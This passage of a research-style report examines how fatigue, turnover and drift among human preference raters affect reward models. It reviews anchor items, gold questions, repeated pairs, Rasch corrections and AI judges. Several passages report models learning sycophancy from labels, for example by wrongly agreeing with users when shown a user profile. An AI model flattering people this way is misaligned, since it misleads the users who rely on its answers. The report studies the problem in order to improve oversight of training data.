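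A rater's consistency alone can't show whether their labels are errors. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could be perfectly consistent while answering different questions. Conversely, a rater torn between two good answers may choose differently on different days without being careless.

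### The missing causal link

No public study appears to trace fatigue, turnover or drift among paid raters through a company's training process to the values of a released model. There is some evidence for each step, but it comes from different systems. Studies of tired or changing raters mostly cover only the effects on labels, and those on length and sycophancy mostly don't examine how their labels were produced.

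Sharma and colleagues' study comes closest to a real product because it covers both human labels and the training of Claude 2, whose reward model was trained partly on them. But it can't show whether the raters who rewarded agreement were tired, new to the work or persuaded by the responses. Ali and colleagues' experiment with contrasting groups connects raters to model behaviour, but it was done outside any company's production process.

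Common labelling problems may also be too small or too scattered to matter. If tired raters guessed on a tenth of comparisons, a 60% preference would become 59%. In an earlier invented example, replacing one prolific rater moved the overall result by 1.4 points. Training could enlarge a shift of that size on an evenly balanced question, but the reward model would have to learn it first, and it takes about 5,000 comparable labels just to distinguish 1.4 points from chance. A model is unlikely to learn a shift unless it affects many similar answers in the same way.

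Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if a fifth of the labels came from distressed raters who shared a 15-point rise in preference for comforting answers, the overall preference would rise by three points, from 50% to 53%. With β at 0.1, that would more than triple the odds of the comforting answer. They chose these values for illustration and say that the size of the effect in real systems has yet to be measured.

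Tracing a finished model's behaviour back to labelling errors is no easier, because other things can produce the same behaviour. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update used users' ratings, but it also made several other changes at the same time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question made 14 models wrongly agree about seven percentage points more often, without any new training.

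## Detecting and correcting the problems

A finished model's behaviour is hard to trace back to faulty labels, so it is better for developers to check the labels as they arrive. Most checks hold something constant, such as the answers or the judge, so that any change in the labels must have another cause.

### Anchor items

To measure a change in raters' standards, a developer mixes anchor items into the ordinary work of each round. Suppose raters give the current model's answers an average of 6.0 out of 10 in one round and 5.9 in a later one, while their average for the anchors falls from 7.0 to 6.6. The anchors are the same as before, so the raters must have become harsher by 0.4 points. Subtracting that shift gives

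(5.9 - 6.0) - (6.6 - 7.0) = 0.3

The model improved by 0.3 points even though its raw score fell.

Chen and colleagues tried this correction on Chatbot Arena, using as anchors the 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For 17 of them, the share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly, so a company watching any one of these 17 would have thought the model was getting worse. For each model, the researchers estimated the monthly shift using only pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that shift from the model's own results. The correction cut the average rise from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19, though three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. Because each model's correction came entirely from votes on other models, this is strong evidence that voters' standards shifted in much the same way for most models.

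Arena voters still wrote new prompts and got new answers. Chen and colleagues point out that fixed prompts and answers would make a stricter anchor, but raters might remember them. If half the raters recall an anchor and repeat their old verdict, a real six-point rise in rejections shows up as three points, and the developer corrects for only half of it. Showing each anchor to new raters avoids this, as long as they judge the way the earlier raters did.

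Subtracting a single average also fails if drift differs by topic. Suppose raters' rejection rate rises by ten percentage points on the unchanged medical answers but stays the same on the unchanged poems. With equal numbers of each, the average shift is five points. Subtracting it makes the model look five points worse at medicine than it is, and five points better at poetry. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports a similar problem in monitoring AI products with an AI judge. A test of the overall average never detected a mild fall in quality on one topic, but separate tests of each topic could.

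Using separate anchors for each topic requires more judgements, and detecting small shifts already requires many. If raters accept 80% of the anchors, a developer needs about 300 anchor judgements in each of two rounds for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point fall in that rate. Detecting a 2.4-point fall, the amount the Arena trend would produce over a six-week contract, takes about 4,500 judgements per round. That is slightly more than all the comparisons Anthropic collected in a typical week of its online phase. Having the same people judge the same anchors in both rounds would reduce the number of judgements needed, but they would be more likely to remember the anchors.

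Anchors also become less useful over time. When raters become stricter, they mostly change their verdicts on borderline answers, and an answer that was borderline last year may look plainly bad next to the current model's answers. The developer has to keep adding new anchors while some of the old ones are still in use.

Even a well-measured shift isn't always an error. Chen and colleagues argue that if users' needs have really risen, a current measure of satisfaction should reflect that. They suggest reporting both the corrected and uncorrected figures, and asking raters separately which answer in each pair is better and whether each one is acceptable.

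### Raters who share batches

Anchors measure changes in standards that raters share. To separate a difference between raters from a change in the model, a developer can have the same raters work on several batches together. In this invented example, rater B takes over most of the work from rater A:

| | A's average score | B's average score | B's share of the work | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
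| First batch | 7.0 | 6.2 | 20% | 6.84 |
| Second batch | 7.5 | 6.7 | 80% | 6.86 |

Each rater's average rises by 0.5 from the first batch to the second, but the raw average barely moves. Rater B scores 0.8 points lower than Rater A in both batches, so moving 60% of the work from A to B lowers the raw average by 0.48 and hides nearly all of the improvement.

This reasoning assumes that answers are assigned to raters at random. If B tends to get harder prompts, some of the 0.8-point gap comes from the prompts. The reasoning also assumes that each rater's severity stays the same. The example can partly test this because it has four averages and only three unknowns: the model's starting level, its improvement, and the gap between the raters. If B's second average had been 6.4, the model would have improved by 0.5 on A's scale but only 0.2 on B's, and the averages wouldn't show which rater had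 changed.

Zhang and Esposito applied this test to the two reviewers of the AI interviewer, who shared nine batches. The test rejected a perfectly constant gap between the reviewers, but the gap showed no trend over time. They concluded that their correction was good enough to measure progress over months but not to judge a single batch. The test would also have missed a change in standards if both reviewers had changed in the same way.

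Zhang and Esposito recommend sending a fraction of every batch to two raters and having at least one rater work on every batch. Assigning the work at random adds almost nothing to the cost, and having two people rate a tenth of the answers adds 10%. The overlap matters most when a developer changes vendors. If everyone from the old vendor leaves before anyone from the new one starts, the developer can't tell from the scores alone whether a shift comes from the new raters' standards or from a change in the model.

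A rater's general harshness cancels out in preference labels, so the developer has to compare other habits, such as how often each rater picks the longer or more cautious answer. This is difficult with live conversations because raters see different conversations. The developer would need to set aside some time for raters to judge the same stored ones.

### Gold questions

Gold questions are better at catching careless work than at measuring taste. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good gold question has a clear answer and looks like the rest of the work.

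Suppose raters must choose the agreed answer on at least eight of ten gold questions to pass. If careful raters choose it 95% of the time, 99% of them pass, as do about 5% of people who click at random. If careful raters choose it only 60% of the time, 83% of them fail.

Gold questions on contested matters can also remove one side of a real disagreement. In the earlier invented example, group X preferred a direct answer 70% of the time and group Y 35% of the time. If the developer treats the direct answer as correct on ten such questions, 38% of group X and about 0.5% of group Y would pass. If the two groups started out equal in size, about 99% of those who passed would belong to group X.

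Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest finding clear questions by choosing pairs on which a reward model is very confident, then having experts check them. They tested a strong public reward model on six sets of human preference labels. On most sets, it matched more than 90% of the human choices among the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident. This method saves the experts time, but the reward model may have learned a shortcut. If it overrates length, many of its most confident choices will be longer answers, and a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass the check. The experts should therefore include pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better.

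In an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, Liu, Cai and colleagues compared realistic gold questions with obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. People who got every realistic question right were more accurate on the rest of the work than people who missed at least one. The gap between people who passed the obvious checks and people who didn't was smaller. The experiment was small, so this is modest evidence that realistic questions are better at identifying careful raters.

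They recommend using a few tens to a hundred questions, because raters can learn to game a small set. In live collection, the developer also has to replace the questions as the model's style changes.

### Expert audits and repeated items

Another check is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs and see how often the rater agrees. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works badly when the two answers are almost equally liked. If a careful rater and an expert each choose the better-liked answer 95% of the time, they agree on 90.5% of pairs. If each chooses it 60% of the time, they agree on only 52%, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% that random clicking would produce.

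Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated the lowest error rate that any audit of raters by experts could achieve on four public datasets. On three of them, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels to assess one rater with reasonable confidence. Checking 300 labels for each of 20 raters would take 6,000 expert judgements. They point out that a company with the budget for this could have the experts do the labelling instead.

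They propose giving raters some pairs twice. In their model, the chance that a rater makes the same choice both times is

1/2 + η(1 - δ)/2

where η is the share of comparisons the rater takes seriously and δ measures how inconsistent even a careful rater is. If δ is 0.1, a careful rater makes the same choice 95% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of comparisons does so 86% of the time. About 50 repeated pairs are enough to catch the careless rater four times out of five, with a one-in-twenty chance of wrongly accusing the careful one.

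Real raters may be much less consistent. The ten raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made the same choice only 68% of the time after three days. If all of them were careful, δ would be 0.64, and someone who guessed on a fifth of comparisons would still match their earlier choices 64% of the time. It would then take about 1,000 repeated pairs per rater to distinguish that person from a careful rater equally well. Repeating pairs sooner would probably raise consistency, but partly because raters would remember their earlier choices.

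The model also assumes that careless raters click at random. But a rater who always picks the longer answer makes the same choice every time and gets a perfect score. If a developer paid raters for consistency, picking by length would be one of the easiest ways to earn the money.

### Pay and personal contact

A company can pay a bonus to everyone who passes its checks, or raise pay in proportion to their scores. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that a fixed bonus gives raters a reason to do just enough to be fairly sure of passing. They compare both schemes with an ideal one in which the company can see how much effort each rater makes. With n checked items, the shortfall from this ideal is proportional to 1/√(n ln n) for the fixed bonus and to 1/n for proportional pay. Increasing the number of checked items from 100 to 400 therefore reduces the shortfall to 44% of its original size with a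 fixed bonus, and to 25% with proportional pay.

This is a theoretical result about raters who weigh money against effort. Real workers may respond by leaving, as many did when Hata and colleagues set a strict accuracy standard. Linking pay to checks can therefore change who the raters are as well as how hard they try.

In its 2020 work on summarisation, OpenAI worked more closely with raters after their preference for copied sentences had caused trouble the year before. Researchers trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room, gave them regular feedback, and kept checking how often the raters agreed with them. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% among the researchers themselves. It is uncertain how much the closer contact helped, because OpenAI also switched to collecting labels in large batches and didn't test the effect of the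 contact separately.

Close contact between researchers and raters can uncover a misunderstanding that gold questions miss, because raters can explain their choices, such as a preference for copied sentences. It takes a lot of researchers' time and is harder with thousands of raters. It may also teach raters to choose what the researchers would choose, which is a drawback if the product is for a much wider group.

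### Statistical corrections

Exam boards often adjust scores with the many-facet Rasch model, which *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies to labels of hate speech. In a version for scoring answers, the natural logarithm of the odds of a rater giving score k instead of the next score down is

ln(P_k/P_(k-1)) = q - d - s - t_k

where q is the quality of the answer, d is the difficulty of doing well on the criterion, s is the rater's severity, and t_k is the threshold for score k. People who use this family of models treat a poor fit as a sign of trouble with the items or raters, and not as a reason to make the formula more flexible.

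Common versions of the many-facet Rasch model assume that a rater's severity doesn't depend on the order in which they rate things. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) relaxes this assumption. That could help with drift, but a model in which every rater's severity can change still needs something fixed, such as anchor items, to distinguish a shift in everyone's standards from a change in the answers.

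In a comparison of two answers, s cancels out. It is more useful to estimate each rater's habits. For length, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B + h(L_A - L_B))))

where L is the length of each answer and h is the rater's own taste for length. The developer fits h along with the scores, then uses only the scores in training. This can remove one rater's unusual fondness for long answers. If everyone has the same habit, though, the formula can't tell whether they are taking a shortcut or whether longer answers really are better.

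Other methods correct for mistakes without identifying who made them. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite estimates that more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets are noisy. Developers can filter out suspicious labels or use label smoothing, which trains the reward model to be, say, 90% sure of each recorded choice instead of 100%. They can also use a loss that allows for a known rate of wrong labels. In the earlier jumper example, a 15% chance of a flipped label reduced an 80% preference to 71%. Reversing the calculation recovers the original:

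(0.71 - 0.15)/(1 - 2 × 0.15) = 0.80

This correction works because the mistakes are random. In the example where hurried raters chose by length, the concise answer won only 48% of comparisons when it should have won 60%. The same correction lowers this to 47%, slightly further from the correct figure. A developer who mistakes a shared shortcut for random noise can therefore make the labels worse.

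Flipping labels can also help when there is good evidence they are wrong. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 26 million preference pairs that had passed their checks. Adding pairs that had failed, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, raised the model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

Anyone using time weights, such as those Son and colleagues add to DPO, must decide how quickly old labels should lose influence. Anchor items could inform that decision. If raters still judge old pairs the same way, drift is little reason to discount old labels.

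Most of these corrections depend on good records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the preference datasets available to researchers often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the rater. They usually lack records of breaks, workload and what the rater had seen earlier. A developer should store a pseudonymous rater ID and the time with every label, along with the versions of the model and instructions. Recording these details is easy during collection, but a developer may be unable to reconstruct them later.

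### Holding back new labels

A developer can also keep new labels out of training until someone has checked them. Doing this for every label loses much of the advantage of fast feedback. As a compromise, the developer can use labels from established raters immediately and hold back only those from new raters.

If a newcomer makes 30 comparisons an hour and one in ten is a gold question, it takes over three hours to reach ten gold questions, which is enough to catch most people who click at random. Someone who guesses on a fifth of comparisons would get 86% of clear gold questions right instead of 95%. As with the repeated pairs, distinguishing that rater from a careful one takes about 50 questions, or roughly 17 hours of work. Meanwhile, the policy trains only on the established raters' preferences. The delay also doesn't catch an established rater whose work gets worse.

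The developer can check a whole batch by fitting one reward model with the new labels and another without them, then comparing the two on labels it trusts. This could expose an obvious fault, such as reversed choices. Rejecting every batch that the current reward model predicts badly would be simpler but risky, because such a batch may contain what the model has yet to learn. That rule could have thrown out the October 2024 labels for Meta's AI characters. The existing reward model predicted them badly, but they made the next one much better at predicting such choices.

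No published experiment seems to compare training with and without such a delay. The argument for it comes from practical experience, especially in 2019, when OpenAI had difficulty removing poor raters before their labels affected training.

### AI judges beside people

An AI judge doesn't get tired or leave for another project, and a fixed version with a fixed prompt doesn't drift. At the prices Li reports, a judgement from a strong model costs only about a sixth of a cent. The judge's usefulness depends on how closely its choices match people's, and whether they continue to do so.

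Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI used people and AI judges to label pairs from public preference datasets, rather than collecting feedback live. In each of eight iterations, people carefully checked a small set of pairs. Language models then labelled a larger set after seeing similar pairs that people had labelled. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the human ones, and chose more pairs like those it got wrong. A later stage extended the process to millions of pairs without further human work.

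In tests on the first iteration, filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points compared with showing them none.

The gain also depended on how the raters worked. It was 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and two answers, 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 when they followed a full procedure that let them use search engines and AI assistants. They weren't allowed to leave the decision entirely to the AI. Each method used a different set of pairs, and the sets differed in quality by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be due to chance. The 3.2-point gain is good evidence for giving raters the time and tools to check facts.

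These results are weaker evidence about AI judges in late 2026, because the judges tested were mid-2025 models at the latest. The researchers suggest that the models' limited ability may explain the poor result. Stronger judges may have narrowed the gap.

Better judges can still come to disagree with people. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) compared 124,615 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, with 81,850 AI reviews. People wrote their reviews year by year from 2018 to 2025, while one family of AI models reviewed papers from all those years in early 2025, using the same prompt.

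Zheng measured how strongly human and AI reviewers' scores were associated with long general words in a paper's abstract. For human reviewers, the coefficient fell from +0.142 in 2018 to -0.015 in 2025. For the AI reviewer, it barely changed, from +0.080 to +0.082. The yearly figures are noisy, but the difference in trends was statistically significant, and none of 40 random word lists produced a difference as large. Human reviewers may have stopped valuing elaborate wording because chatbots had made it easy to produce, though the data don't show why.

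The correlation between the human and AI scores was 0.245, which Zheng considers close to the usual agreement between two human reviewers. A developer who checked only the total scores could have missed that the AI was still rewarding something people had stopped rewarding. An AI judge that learns from old preference labels could have the same problem, so a developer should also compare the features it rewards with those recent raters reward.

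The study covered one conference and measured wording only in abstracts. Submissions grew more than tenfold over the period, so the later reviewers were probably different people from the earlier ones. Zheng's method shows that human judgements changed relative to the AI's, but not whether individual reviewers changed their minds.

Zheng used a fixed AI judge to detect a change in people. Li did the reverse, using fixed human labels to detect a change in an AI judge. Li's method is useful because a company that rents its judge from another developer may get a new version without notice. The judge regularly rescores a fixed set of items, and a statistical test compares its scores with the stored human ones. The items stay the same even if the product gets worse, so a shift in their scores points to a change in the judge.

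When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the test detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. When Li switched to a stricter prompt, the test correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another. The whole monitoring system cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item.

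Li also tested a common alternative, which is to repeat an ordinary significance test after every new result. This raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Developers who check human anchors every day could also get false alarms this way unless their test accounts for repeated checks.

### Matching remedies to problems

| Problem | Best-supported remedy | Strength of the evidence |
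|---|---|---|
| New raters score more harshly | Random assignment, with raters sharing batches | Good for scores, from one detailed study; little for preference labels |
| All raters become stricter | Comparisons for training, and anchor items for verdicts on single answers | Good on Chatbot Arena; untested with paid raters |
| Raters change what they value | Anchor items for each topic | Plausible, but little direct evidence |
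| Random clicking | Clear, realistic gold questions | Moderate: theory and one experiment with 90 people |
| Shared shortcuts, such as choosing by length | Reading samples of the work, and giving raters tools to check answers | Moderate for the tools; mostly practical experience for the reading |
| Fatigue | Repeated items to detect it, and breaks | Weak: breaks kept people working longer but didn't clearly improve accuracy |
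| Stale labels | New labels on current answers, pooled with old ones | Good in simulations; moderate with human raters |
| Bad labels reaching training | Holding back newcomers' labels | Weak: practical experience, with no direct test |
| An AI judge changes | Fixed items with stored human labels | Good: two datasets and two real changes |
| People's preferences move away from an AI judge's | Recent human labels, and checks on which features each rewards | Good evidence of the problem; little on the remedy |
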